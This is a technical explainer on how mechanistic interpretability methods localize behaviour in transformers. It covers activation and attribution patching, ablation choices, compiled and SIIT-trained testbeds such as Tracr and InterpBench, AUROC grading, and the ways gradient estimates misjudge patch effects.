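# Failures of localization methods in large language models that small testbeds do not show

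## How researchers find the parts of a model that cause a behaviour

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its output. A basic task in the field is localization, which means finding the parts that cause a given behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. A localization method scores a model's parts by how much they contribute to that behaviour. Researchers often test these methods on small models whose inner workings they already know, then use them on models thousands of times larger.

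### The transformer as a graph

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Most language models today are transformers, and localization work mostly describes them the way *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) does. For each token, the model holds a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's starting values and everything the earlier layers have added. At the end, the model turns the stream into one number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token.

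Two kinds of part write to the stream. Attention heads move information from one token's position to another's, while MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons, blocks of simple artificial neurons) work on one position at a time. Heads in the same layer run independently and their outputs add up, so it makes sense to score each head separately. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and the field has used as a standard test model ever since, has 117 million parameters in 12 layers. Each layer has 12 heads and one MLP layer, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLP layers. Each head and each MLP layer is a component, and researchers can also treat single neurons or learned features as components.

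All components share one stream, so each can read what any earlier component has written. An edge is a connection from the output of one component to the input of a later one. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, report 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. Nearly all of them (31,320 by our count) end in attention heads, because each head has three separate inputs. Two determine which tokens the head attends to, and the third determines what it copies from them.

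### Activation patching

The best-studied behaviour in this literature is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", a model should continue with "Mary", the name that is not the subject of the second clause. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda looks for the components that matter by pairing this clean prompt with an altered one, which most papers call "corrupted". The only change is that Mary gives the bag, so the right answer becomes "John". Nanda measures the behaviour by the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

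Activation patching then takes three runs of the model:

1. Run the clean prompt and save the output of every component. The logit difference should be positive.
2. Run the altered prompt. The logit difference should now be negative.
3. Run the altered prompt again, but overwrite the output of one chosen component, say one attention head, with the value saved in the first run. Let the later layers compute as usual and read off the logit difference.

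Suppose the three runs give +3, −3 and −1.5. Patching the head moved the result by 1.5 out of a possible 6, so the head scores 0.25. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, normalise scores this way, so 0 means the patch had no effect and 1 means it fully restored the clean answer. The researcher then repeats the third run for every component of interest.

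The logit difference is useful in practice because it cancels the effect of parts of the model that only identify that a name should come next, since these raise both logits about equally. It doesn't remove every bias. Nanda found that one fixed term in GPT-2 small favours "John" by about 1 logit whatever the sentence, which is a third of the whole effect. This term only cancels after averaging over pairs of prompts with the names swapped. With that averaging, he got fairly clear results from patching the whole residual stream at one layer and position at a time. The deciding information was at the second mention of the subject through the early layers, and moved to the last token of the prompt around layers 7 and 8.

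A patch can only reveal components that respond to the difference between the two prompts, so the choice of altered prompt in effect helps define the task. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of "The Colosseum is in". If the altered prompt names the Louvre instead, patching finds the components that deal with the landmark. If it is an Italian translation, patching finds the components that track the prompt's language and may miss those that recall the city.

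The three runs above put clean values into an altered run, which tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Putting altered values into a clean run tests whether the component is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy case to show that the two tests can give different results. If component C works only when A and B are both right, restoring A alone does nothing because B is still wrong, but altering A alone breaks the behaviour. If C needs only one of the two, restoring A alone restores the behaviour, but altering A alone does nothing because B is still right.

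Activation patching is also an imperfect reference, even though faster methods are judged by how well they reproduce its results. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, Zhang and Nanda patched one head at a time and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they measured effects by logit difference, they detected only one of the three heads that copy the correct name to the output.

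### What to put in place of the removed value

Ablation means removing a component's contribution, most simply by setting its output to zero. When Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild*, they found that zeroing gave noisy results. They argued that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components may depend on the removed component's average output. They instead used mean ablation, which sets the output to its average over a set of reference prompts. The reference prompts were sentences of the same form with three unrelated names, so the average preserves the information that a name belongs in a given position but not which name it is.

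The third option is to use the value the component takes on another input, as in activation patching. This method, called resample ablation or an interchange intervention, ensures that the component only takes values it would really produce. A variant adds random noise to the embeddings of the key words, but Zhang and Nanda advise against it. In their tests of factual recall on GPT-2 XL, a larger model in the same family as GPT-2 small, adding noise produced a clear peak of importance around layer 16. The peak mostly vanished when they instead replaced the landmark named in the prompt with a different one.

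Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced ACDC, an algorithm that works backwards from the output, tries removing each edge in turn and keeps those whose removal changes the output by more than a set threshold. They tested it on two tiny transformers whose circuits they knew exactly. ACDC did poorly on both when it replaced activations with values from altered inputs, but recovered both circuits perfectly, at any threshold above zero, when it replaced them with zeros. A method's score on a known circuit therefore depends partly on the choice of ablation. In this case zeros worked better, although Wang and colleagues had rejected them for a naturally trained model.

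### Attribution patching

Activation patching needs a fresh run of the model for every component, so its cost rises in step with the number of components. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, call an exhaustive sweep potentially too expensive for the largest models. Attribution patching replaces the sweep with an estimate. For a component with output a and a behaviour measure m, such as the logit difference, the estimated effect of the patch is

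effect ≈ (a_clean − a_altered) · ∂m/∂a

where the gradient ∂m/∂a comes from the altered run. The gradient records how much m would change for a small nudge to each number in a. Multiplying it by the actual change and summing gives a forecast of the patch's effect. If a head's output had only two numbers, (2, 1) on the clean prompt and (0, 3) on the altered one, the change would be (2, −2). With a gradient of (0.5, 0.1) the estimate is 2 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8.

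Attribution patching is fast because a single backward pass, the same operation used in training, computes the gradients for all components at once. The method also needs one forward pass on each of the two prompts to get the components' activations. After these three passes, each score takes only a multiplication and a sum. Nanda estimated the speed-up for GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt. The model has 1,200 heads, so patching every head at every position takes 120,000 forward passes. A backward pass takes roughly as much compute as two forward passes, so attribution patching takes the equivalent of about four forward passes and is around 30,000 times faster.

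Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, used the same method to score every edge, but ran the comparison in the opposite direction, from clean to altered. An edge's score is the change in the sending component's output times the gradient at the receiving component's input.

The method is less accurate than activation patching because a gradient gives the slope at only one point. The estimate is exact only if m changes in a straight line between the altered value and the clean one. In Nanda's experience, it is fairly accurate for small components, such as the output of one head, but poor for the whole residual stream. He recommended using the method for exploration and confirming the top candidates with activation patching. As he recognized, this confirmation step removes components that scored too high but misses false negatives, which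 are components that matter but scored near zero. Kramár and colleagues identified two kinds of failure that produce these false negatives.

### From scores to a circuit

A circuit is a subset of components and edges that researchers claim is enough to produce the behaviour. To get one from a list of scores, they rank the edges, keep those above a threshold, ablate everything else and test whether the model can still do the task. Syed and colleagues kept the edges with the highest absolute scores. Ranking by positive score alone would drop components that push against the right answer, such as the heads Wang and colleagues found in the IOI circuit. Hanna and colleagues instead built the circuit by greedy search, which gave better circuits from the same scores.

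The test run works as follows. The model receives the clean prompt. Along each edge in the circuit, a component gets whatever the sending component has computed in this run; along every other edge it gets the value from the altered prompt. With all edges in the circuit this is just the clean run, and with none it is the altered run. Faithfulness measures where the result falls between those two ends. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define it as

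f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where N is the full model, C is the circuit with everything outside it ablated, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. Say the full model has a logit difference of 3, the fully ablated one has −1, and the circuit reaches 2.4. Then f = 3.4 / 4 = 0.85. A score of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing and 1 means that it matches the full model. Scores above 1 can occur, for example when the circuit leaves out heads that work against the answer.

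Older figures need some care because not everyone computed them this way. Wang and colleagues reported that their 26-head IOI circuit achieves 87% of the full model's performance, based on a logit difference 0.46 below the full model's 3.56. This calculation leaves out m(∅), the fully ablated model's score. If that score is near zero, the omission makes little difference, but if it were 1, the circuit's faithfulness would be 0.82.

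A larger discrepancy comes from which edges the test leaves intact. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of each component in the circuit, including edges that the method did not select. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared this with keeping only the selected edges, in five models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Keeping every outgoing edge raised the apparent accuracy of circuits by up to 85 percentage points, so a faithfulness score means little without a description of the test.

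### The tasks

Besides IOI, researchers often use four other tasks. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) introduced Greater-Than, in which the model reads "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should continue with a number above 32. The altered prompt changes the last two digits of the start year to 01. In factual recall, the model has to complete a stored fact, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". The altered prompt usually replaces the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum, an example still used in *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts. In induction, the model has to continue a pattern from earlier in the text, such as completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". In multiple choice, the model has to name the letter of the correct option, and in the simplest version the prompt contains the answer ("A box is brown. What color is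 a box?").

Some models are too small to do all of these tasks. Mueller and colleagues tested four models on simple multiple-choice questions of this kind, and GPT-2 small got 6% right while Llama-3.1 8B, a Meta model with eight billion parameters, got 92%. Looking for a multiple-choice circuit is pointless in a model that cannot answer the questions. All four models did reasonably well on IOI, though the largest did worst, at 71%. Comparing a small model on Greater-Than with a large one on multiple choice changes both the task and the model size.

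### From a known circuit to an unknown one

Nobody knows the true circuit in a naturally trained model, meaning a language model that learned from text with no circuit imposed on it. Early work therefore checked methods against circuits that people had found by hand. Syed and colleagues found that gradient scores, which take little compute, recovered these circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks, but they warned that the hand-found circuits are themselves imperfect.

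A testbed is a model whose true circuit is known by construction, either because a program wrote its weights or because its training forced it to use a chosen circuit. Researchers can therefore check which of the circuit's edges a method found and which it missed. On a large natural model they have only indirect measures, mainly faithfulness, and the two kinds of measure can disagree. Hanna and colleagues found that circuits from plain gradient scores overlapped heavily with reference circuits in GPT-2 small but were less faithful than circuits from an improved version of the method. *MIB* includes both kinds of test, using natural models and a small model with a known IOI circuit.

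A method that works on a small model with a known circuit may still fail on a model with billions of parameters, in any of four suspected ways. The gradient may estimate the effects of patching badly. The number of candidate components may grow until the ones that matter are hard to pick out. The circuits may get larger. The result may come to depend on where the researcher sets the threshold. Researchers have reported all four, but model size may not be the cause in every case. The task, the architecture or the method might have produced the same failure in a small model.

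## How small models with known circuits are built

The best-known tool for compiling a program into a testbed's weights is Tracr. The main method for training a transformer to use a chosen circuit is strict interchange intervention training (SIIT). Researchers have used both to build models of the same small program, which makes the two methods easy to compare.

### Compiling a program into weights

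*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár et al., 2023) introduced a compiler for RASP, a programming language whose operations match what the parts of a transformer can do. Every RASP variable is a sequence with one value per token. An elementwise operation changes each value separately, which an MLP layer can do. A select-aggregate operation moves information between positions, which an attention head can do. "Select" marks which positions to read from for each position, and "aggregate" averages a variable over those positions.

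The program frac_prevs uses one operation of each kind to compute what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter "x". Given "x a c x", the elementwise operation produces the variable is_x, with values 1, 0, 0, 1. The select-aggregate operation then averages is_x over all positions up to the current one, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

Tracr turns a program into a transformer in six steps:

1. It traces the program into a graph with one node per operation.
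2. It lists the values each variable could take. The list is finite because the vocabulary and the input length are.
3. It translates each node into an MLP block or an attention block from a library of hand-designed ones. An MLP block that maps categories to categories is simply a lookup table.
4. It assigns the blocks to layers, so that each block comes after those it depends on.
5. It gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, which no other variable uses anywhere in the network.
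6. It writes out the weight matrices.

Tracr compiles frac_prevs into a model with 14 numbers per token in its residual stream. Twelve hold the input, one holds is_x and one holds the answer. Tracr's architecture alternates attention and MLP layers and always starts with attention, so the model has four layers although the computation needs only two. The first MLP layer computes is_x, and one head in the second attention layer computes the fraction. These two components are the true circuit. The first attention layer and the last MLP layer do nothing.

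Compiled models are easy to produce in bulk. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, generated a large dataset of programs with their compiled weights and trained another model to recover each program from its weights. The decompiling model reproduced over 30% of the test programs exactly, and over 70% of the programs it produced behaved the same as the originals. This suggests that compiled weights are more regular than those of ordinary language models, for which nobody has a comparable general method.

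### What compiled models leave out

*INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) lists several differences between compiled and trained transformers. Most of the weights and activations in a compiled model are zero, and the task uses only a small part of the activations. Compiled models also have no superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Superposition matters for localization because it means that changing one feature can disturb others. This cannot happen in a Tracr model because each variable has its own dimensions.

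Tracr also omits layer normalization, which most language models use to rescale the residual stream before it enters each component. This rescaling makes the effect of one component's output depend on the size of everything else in the stream. In a Tracr model, the path from one component's output to the next component's input is exactly linear.

Lindner and colleagues tried to make their compiled models more realistic by freezing the weights and training a single matrix to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The frac_prevs model worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. A model that sorts numbers also kept nearly perfect accuracy, but the average cosine similarity between its layers' outputs and the original's was only about 0.8, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. The original model stored each token's target position as one of several separate categories,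 while the compressed model seemed to store it as a single number. Compression made the model more realistic, but the source program no longer described exactly how it worked.

Lindner and colleagues advise treating a test on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". They also doubt that anyone will ever compile a full language model.

### Training a transformer to match a program

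SIIT trains a new transformer to reproduce both the internal steps and the outputs of a compiled model. Gupta and colleagues first match each working part of the compiled model to a component of the new transformer. They match each MLP layer to the MLP layer at the same depth, and each head to a randomly chosen head in the same layer. The new transformer has more heads than the program needs, so some components have no match.

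Training then uses pairs of inputs, a base input b and a second input s. Write P for the compiled program, T for the transformer in training and y for the correct answer on b. The training has three loss terms, each of which measures the distance between two outputs:

- interchange loss: Loss( P(b) with part V taken from s, T(b) with the component that plays V taken from s )
- strictness loss: Loss( y, T(b) with a component that has no role taken from s )
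- behaviour loss: Loss( y, T(b) )

The frac_prevs model in InterpBench, Gupta and colleagues' collection of models, has two layers, each with four heads and one MLP. Two of these ten components have a role: the first MLP, which should compute is_x, and one head in the second layer. Suppose the base input is "x a c x", with the answer 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, and the second input is "c a a x", with the answer 0, 0, 0, 1/4. If we run the program on the base input but take is_x from the second input, is_x becomes 0, 0, 0, 1 and the answer becomes 0, 0, 0, 1/4. The interchange loss trains the transformer to give this same answer when we replace the first MLP's output with its output on the second input. If we instead replace the output of one of the eight components without a role, the answer should stay at 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, and the strictness loss penalises any change. The behaviour loss trains the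 transformer to answer correctly when we replace nothing.

Gupta and colleagues added the strictness loss to an older method, interchange intervention training. The older method never intervenes on components outside the intended circuit, so they can still contribute to the computation. In models trained without the strictness loss, many of these components had large effects on the output, and adding the loss nearly eliminated those effects.

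The 16 main models were trained until every swap gave the right result on the validation data, which usually took one to eight hours on a single GPU. The weight of the strictness loss ranged from 0.4 to 10 depending on the program, and the frac_prevs model needed the highest. The other two losses each had a weight of 1.

SIIT produces weights that look much more like an ordinary network's than compiled weights do. Gupta and colleagues compared the frac_prevs models with a transformer that learned the same task without constraints. Measured by KL divergence, which quantifies how much two distributions differ, the compiled model's weights differed from the unconstrained model's by 6.87 and the SIIT model's by 0.16. They also pruned models of each kind with ACDC, the edge-removal algorithm, at a range of thresholds. Across five tasks, the accuracy of the SIIT models had an average correlation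 of 0.80 with that of the unconstrained models, compared with 0.57 for the compiled models. These comparisons show that SIIT models resemble other small transformers with a single task, but they don't test whether SIIT models resemble a language model trained on text.

### How large the models are

InterpBench has 86 models. Gupta and colleagues count 85 that come from RASP programs and one that performs a simplified version of the IOI task. The IOI model has 6 layers with 4 heads each, about 300,000 weights outside its embeddings, and a residual stream of 64 numbers per token, compared with 768 in GPT-2 small. Its circuit has three steps, each corresponding to a whole layer, so it is much coarser than the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues described in GPT-2 small.

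Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, give edge counts for the 16 cases on which they tested localization methods, 15 of them from InterpBench. The counts match transformers with two to seven layers and four heads per layer. The table lists them alongside the counts for the IOI model and GPT-2 small, with all edges counted the same way.

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Edges |
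|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest of the 16 cases | 2 | 4 | 110 |
| Median of the 16 cases | 3 | 4 | 262 |
| InterpBench IOI model | 6 | 4 | 1,108 |
| Largest of the 16 cases | 7 | 4 | 1,520 |
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 12 | 32,491 |

The true circuits in the 16 cases have between 2 and 66 edges, with a median of 18. For grading, InterpBench merges each head's three inputs (query, key and value) into one, after which the median circuit contains 5.7% of the model's edges. The merging is necessary because SIIT controls only what a head outputs, not whether that output depends on which positions the head attends to or on what it copies from them. InterpBench therefore cannot test whether a method picks the right input to a head.

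### Grading with AUROC

Researchers usually grade a localization method on a testbed by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). To compute it, they rank all edges by score and lower a threshold step by step, recording at each step the share of true edges and the share of false edges above it. The curve plots the first share against the second.

AUROC can be understood more simply as the chance that a randomly chosen true edge scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect ranking gets 1 and a random one gets about 0.5. Suppose a model has ten edges, two of them true, and a method ranks the true ones first and fourth. The first ranks above all eight false edges and the fourth ranks above six of them, so the AUROC is 14/16, or 0.875.

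Mueller and colleagues used this grade for an InterpBench-style IOI model they trained for their benchmark. As a check, they also assigned its edges random scores, which gave an average of 0.44 over three attempts.

AUROC doesn't depend on any single threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing methods, but it can be misleading when true edges are rare. Suppose a model has 262 edges, of which 15 are true, and a method ranks 15 false edges above all the true ones. Each true edge still ranks above 232 of the 247 false edges, so the AUROC is 0.94, even though a circuit made from the top 15 edges would contain no true edges.

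A milder version of this problem can occur in real results. Tan and colleagues trained a neural network to predict circuits, and its median AUROC on their 16 cases was 0.946. But when it could choose no more edges than the true circuit had, it found a median of 46% of the true edges, and a median of 53% of the edges it chose were true.

### What trained testbeds leave out

Real models have many components that matter a little, and the strictness loss removes them. Gupta and colleagues measured how often the answer changes when one component's output is replaced with its output on another input. In their IOI model, the median was 99% for components in the circuit, and no component outside it exceeded 0.1%. They ran the same test on GPT-2 small, using the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand. The median was 1.4% inside the circuit and 0.8% outside it, and some components outside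 had larger effects than some inside. These figures exclude the first MLP layer, which Wang and colleagues had not studied. Replacing that layer's output changed the answer almost every time.

In the testbed, almost any threshold between 1% and 40% separates the circuit from the rest of the model, but no threshold does in GPT-2 small. Errors in the hand-found circuit may explain part of the overlap. But the effects inside that circuit are also weak, and Gupta and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 small spreads the computation over more components or has backups for them.

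In the testbeds, a component outside the circuit has no effect when a researcher replaces it alone with its value on another input or with its average. Replacing it with zero can have an effect, because SIIT allows outside components to add a constant to the output, and zeroing removes that constant. In a model that compares the number of opening and closing brackets, zeroing a component outside the circuit changed the answer 75% of the time at the median.

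Removing many components at once can also make a model less accurate. When Gupta and colleagues set everything outside the frac_prevs circuit to its average, none of the model's answers stayed within 0.05 of the correct value, and only 84% stayed within 0.25, which is a large error for a fraction between 0 and 1. Across the 14 main classification models, accuracy after the same test ranged from 63% to 100%. Gupta and colleagues point out that replacing many activations at once can push a model into states it never reaches in normal use. Another possible cause is that the original strictness loss tested one component at a time, so it could not detect outside components that compensate for each other. For the 69 models they added later, they swapped a random half of the outside components together to discourage such backups.

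SIIT models have three further limits:

- Each model does one task. A language model does thousands with the same components, and Gupta and colleagues say that their models have too few features to show superposition.
- The models that come from RASP programs inherit Tracr's lack of layer normalization.
- Their gradients are very small. Gupta and colleagues noticed this on inspection and thought it might come from training the models until every swap gave a perfect result.

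The small gradients complicate the case for testing methods on small models first. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that cannot find the circuit in such simple models will not give faithful results in large ones. This is reasonable for methods that patch activations directly, but a gradient-based method could fail on an SIIT model because of how the model was trained and still work on a naturally trained one.

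### Why it is hard to make more of them

Training transformers to match the programs is harder than finding programs. TracrBench, a collection of RASP programs and their compiled models, contains 121 programs, according to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), and InterpBench uses 59 of them.

Tan and colleagues needed more cases to train their network, so they applied SIIT to 30 candidates from TracrBench. One program did not compile within their time limit. They trained transformers for the other 29, reloaded each from its saved weights, and checked whether it reproduced its program's behaviour on new inputs. Only 8 did. The success rate might have been higher on a fresh sample of programs, since InterpBench probably already included many of the easier ones. At least five of the eight new models have true circuits of three edges or fewer, so the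 new models add little to the range of circuit sizes.

The existing collection of 86 models also contains many duplicate circuits. Tan and colleagues left out its two IOI models and a third model, which was defective. Of the remaining 83, they discarded 48 because their circuits were identical to those of 8 models they kept. These duplicates probably occur because many of the programs apply one function to each number separately, such as squaring it, taking its cosine or adding one. Tracr turns any such function into a single MLP layer, so programs that compute different functions have the same circuit.

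There are still few more realistic alternatives. Gupta and colleagues proposed training each model to implement many circuits at once, which would make it more like a language model. They also proposed controlling parts smaller than an attention head. Another approach is to prove mathematically that a circuit found in an ordinary network is correct. Tan and colleagues note that such proofs so far work only for small models and do not show that the circuit is the only correct one. They know of no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer.

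## Why a gradient can misjudge the effect of a patch

In mathematical terms, attribution patching is a first-order Taylor expansion, which ignores how a curve bends. As before, a is a component's output and m is the behaviour measure. Write δ for the change that the patch makes to a. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error, meaning the true effect minus the estimate, as

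E = ½ δᵀHδ + Φ

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which shows how fast the gradient changes as each number in a changes. The product δᵀHδ is the curvature of m in the direction of the patch. Φ is the remainder, and its size is at most L‖δ‖³/6, where L is an upper bound on how fast the curvature changes between the original and patched values of a. If a patch doubles in size, the quadratic term grows fourfold and the bound on the remainder grows eightfold, so the gradient's estimate tends to have a larger error for large patches than for small ones.

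The formula holds for a smooth model of any size. Researchers have traced the largest errors in transformers to attention weights near 0 or 1, to effects that nearly cancel, and to curvature elsewhere in the network.

### Attention weights near 0 or 1

An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each position it could read. Each comparison gives a number called an attention logit. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides by the total, which gives weights that sum to 1. If only one key changes, its weight follows an S-shaped curve as its logit rises, and the curve is flat near 0 and near 1. A weight in either flat part is called saturated.

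Suppose the exponentials of the other keys' logits add up to 1. A key with logit x then gets a weight of 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Before the patch, x is 6, so the weight is 0.998 and the head attends almost entirely to this position. The patch lowers x to −2, which reduces the weight to 0.119, a fall of 0.88. But the slope of the weight at x = 6 is only about 0.0025, so the gradient predicts a fall of 0.0025 × 8, or 0.02. This estimate is about 45 times too small, and it makes the key look unimportant.

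For the reverse patch, the slope at −2 is 0.105, so the gradient predicts a rise of 0.84, close to the true 0.88. The gradient can therefore miss or detect a key in the same pair of prompts, depending on which prompt is used to compute it. A patch that starts on the steep part of the curve and ends on a flat part gives an overestimate, which is less harmful because checking with activation patching would reveal it.

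Kramár and colleagues found signs of saturation in the openly released language model Pythia-12B. They prompted the model for the country of a city, which was Barcelona in the original prompt and Beijing in the altered one. Many queries and keys had an estimated rank far below their true rank, and many of these had large changes in attention weight.

Their remedy, the query-key fix, recomputes the softmax with the patched query or key, then multiplies the actual change in attention weight by the gradient of m with respect to that weight. In the example, the method would use the true fall of 0.88 instead of 0.02. Doing this for all queries and keys adds less compute than two forward passes. On the Barcelona prompt, the fix accounted for most of the improvement in the ranks of attention components.

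The query-key fix makes only the softmax step exact, and everything after it is still a linear estimate. It also applies only when the patched component is itself a query or a key. If the patch changes an earlier head's output, which then changes a key several layers later, the estimate still relies on the slope of the later softmax.

Saturation can occur in a single attention head, so a one-layer model can produce it. Kramár and colleagues tested models with at least 410 million parameters, but the example does not depend on model size. A small testbed will show the gradient's error if its attention weights are close enough to 0 or 1 and the patch moves them far enough. InterpBench could show this error only as a low score for a head's merged input.

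### Taking several smaller steps

Adding the quadratic term ½ δᵀHδ to the estimate raises the predicted fall in the example only from 0.02 to 0.10. At a logit of 6 the curve is nearly flat and bends very little, so its slope and curvature there give little indication of the steep stretch between 4 and −2. A better estimate needs information from points between the original and patched values.

Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, averages the gradient over several such points. If the logit falls from 6 to −2 in four equal steps, the midpoints of the steps are 5, 3, 1 and −1. The slopes there are about 0.007, 0.045, 0.197 and 0.197, and their average is 0.111. Multiplying that average by 8, the total drop in the logit, gives a predicted fall of 0.89.

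If only one component moves along the path, the result approaches the exact effect of activation patching as the number of points grows, but each component needs its own set of backward passes. Another version takes less compute because it moves all components at once and gets every score from the same few passes. Hanna and colleagues tested improved edge scores of this type. Zhang and Wang point out that this version measures something different from the effect of activation patching, because each gradient also reflects the changes in all the other components.

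Zhang and Wang's own correction adds the quadratic term without computing the full Hessian H. It takes the dot product of the gradient with δ and differentiates the result, which requires one extra backward pass and gives the Hessian-vector product Hδ. The dot product of Hδ with δ is then the curvature along the patch. For patches too large for a single correction, a multi-step version divides δ into K equal steps and applies the gradient and quadratic terms at the start of each. This reduces the upper bound on the remaining error by a factor of K².

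The table applies these methods to the example in both directions. All figures are changes in attention weight.

| Method | Logit falls from 6 to −2 | Logit rises from −2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| True change | −0.88 | +0.88 |
| One gradient | −0.02 | +0.84 |
| Gradient plus quadratic term | −0.10 | +3.40 |
| Integrated gradients, four midpoints | −0.89 | +0.89 |
| Gradient plus quadratic term, five steps | −0.92 | +0.91 |
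| Softmax recomputed (query-key fix) | −0.88 | +0.88 |

The +3.40 is impossible because an attention weight cannot exceed 1. The curve bends upward at −2, and a one-step correction extends that bend far beyond the point where the real curve levels off. Zhang and Wang saw this kind of overshoot on the IOI task in Pythia-410M, where one-step correction made the estimates much worse than no correction, while five steps improved them.

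### Effects that nearly cancel

A component can affect the output directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, by changing what later components do. Suppose that patching a head in the first layer of a four-layer model directly raises the logit difference by 2.0, but also changes the output of an MLP in the third layer, which lowers it by 1.8. The total effect is 0.2. If the gradient gives the direct effect exactly but overstates the indirect effect by 10%, at −1.98, the estimated total is 0.02. That is a tenth of the true effect, even though the estimate for each path is off by no more than 10%.

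Kramár and colleagues proposed GradDrop for this problem. It repeats the backward pass once per layer, with the gradient through that layer's output set to zero, which breaks up the cancellation. In the example, dropping the third layer removes the indirect path and gives an estimate of 2.0. Dropping the first layer, which contains the head, gives 0. Dropping the second or fourth leaves the estimate at 0.02. GradDrop adds up the absolute values and divides by the number of layers minus one, so the score is 2.04 / 3, or 0.68. This is more than three times the true effect, but the head no longer looks unimportant, and activation patching can then give the correct value.

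The combination of GradDrop and the query-key fix is called AtP*. As evidence that cancellation caused the errors GradDrop repaired, Kramár and colleagues divided each neuron's direct effect by its total effect, a ratio that is 10 in the example above. In Pythia-12B, the three worst false negatives among neurons that GradDrop corrected had ratios of 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 for neurons with any direct effect. The first two ratios fit the explanation well. The neuron with a ratio of 0 had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between indirect paths.

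Whether two effects cancel often depends on the exact prompt. Averaging over many prompts therefore reduces the benefit of GradDrop, and Kramár and colleagues recommend GradDrop mainly for analysing a single pair of prompts. They also take the absolute value of each prompt's estimate before averaging, so that positive and negative estimates do not cancel.

Nanda describes a case where the gradient overestimates a patch's effect. Some heads in GPT-2 small are backups that change their behaviour when a head that copies the correct name stops working. The changes in a backup head can cancel over a full patch, so activation patching finds little effect, but they do not cancel partway through, so the gradient can be large. Nanda considers this error useful because it draws attention to a redundant head that activation patching would miss.

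Cancellation requires a direct path and at least one later component that responds nonlinearly. One layer is enough, because a head's output can reach the logits directly and also pass through the MLP in the same layer. Extra layers add indirect paths, which give effects more chances to cancel, but Kramár and colleagues did not test this by varying depth alone. Testbeds built from short programs probably show less cancellation than their depth allows, since computing a value in one step and counteracting it in another would serve little purpose in such programs.

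### Curvature in the rest of the network

A gradient estimate can be wrong when a patch changes two quantities that are multiplied together, even if no attention weight is near its limits and no effects cancel. A head's contribution from a position is the attention weight times the value it copies from there, and a patch in an earlier layer can change both. Suppose it raises a later head's attention weight from 0.2 to 0.6 and the copied value from 1 to 3. The product rises from 0.2 to 1.8, a change of 1.6. The gradient estimate is the change in weight times the old value, 0.4 × 1, plus the change in value times the old weight, 2 × 0.2. This gives 0.8, half the true effect.

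The missing 0.8 is the product of the two changes, 0.4 × 2. This is the quadratic term, so a single second-order correction gives the right answer. The earlier head's output passes through no activation function of its own. The curve is nonlinear only because of how a later head uses that output, so two attention layers are enough to produce the error.

Zhang and Wang turn the quadratic term into a warning sign. Their reliability score divides its size by the size of the original estimate:

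R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |estimate|)

In the product example, R is 0.8 / 0.8 = 1, which means the error may be as large as the estimate. R would also flag the cancelling head if that head's error comes from the quadratic term, because 0.18 / 0.02 is 9. For the attention weight, R is about 4 when the logit falls and about 3 when it rises. The warning is a false alarm when the logit rises, because the gradient alone was nearly right in that case.

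R produces many false alarms. On Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang recommend investigating components with R above 0.3. That threshold caught 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. R is most useful for deciding where to use extra computation. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, correcting only the components with R above 0.1 gave 97% of the benefit of correcting them all.

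In that model, attribution patching badly underestimated the effect of head L4H11 (layer 4, head 11). Over 50 IOI prompts, the head's true effect was 0.765, the seventh largest of the 144 heads, but attribution patching estimated it at 0.174, which ranked 27th. The hand-found IOI circuit has 26 heads, so a researcher who kept that many would have dropped L4H11. Confirming those 26 with activation patching would not have brought it back, because L4H11 would not have been tested. The other 25 of the true top 26 heads were all kept.

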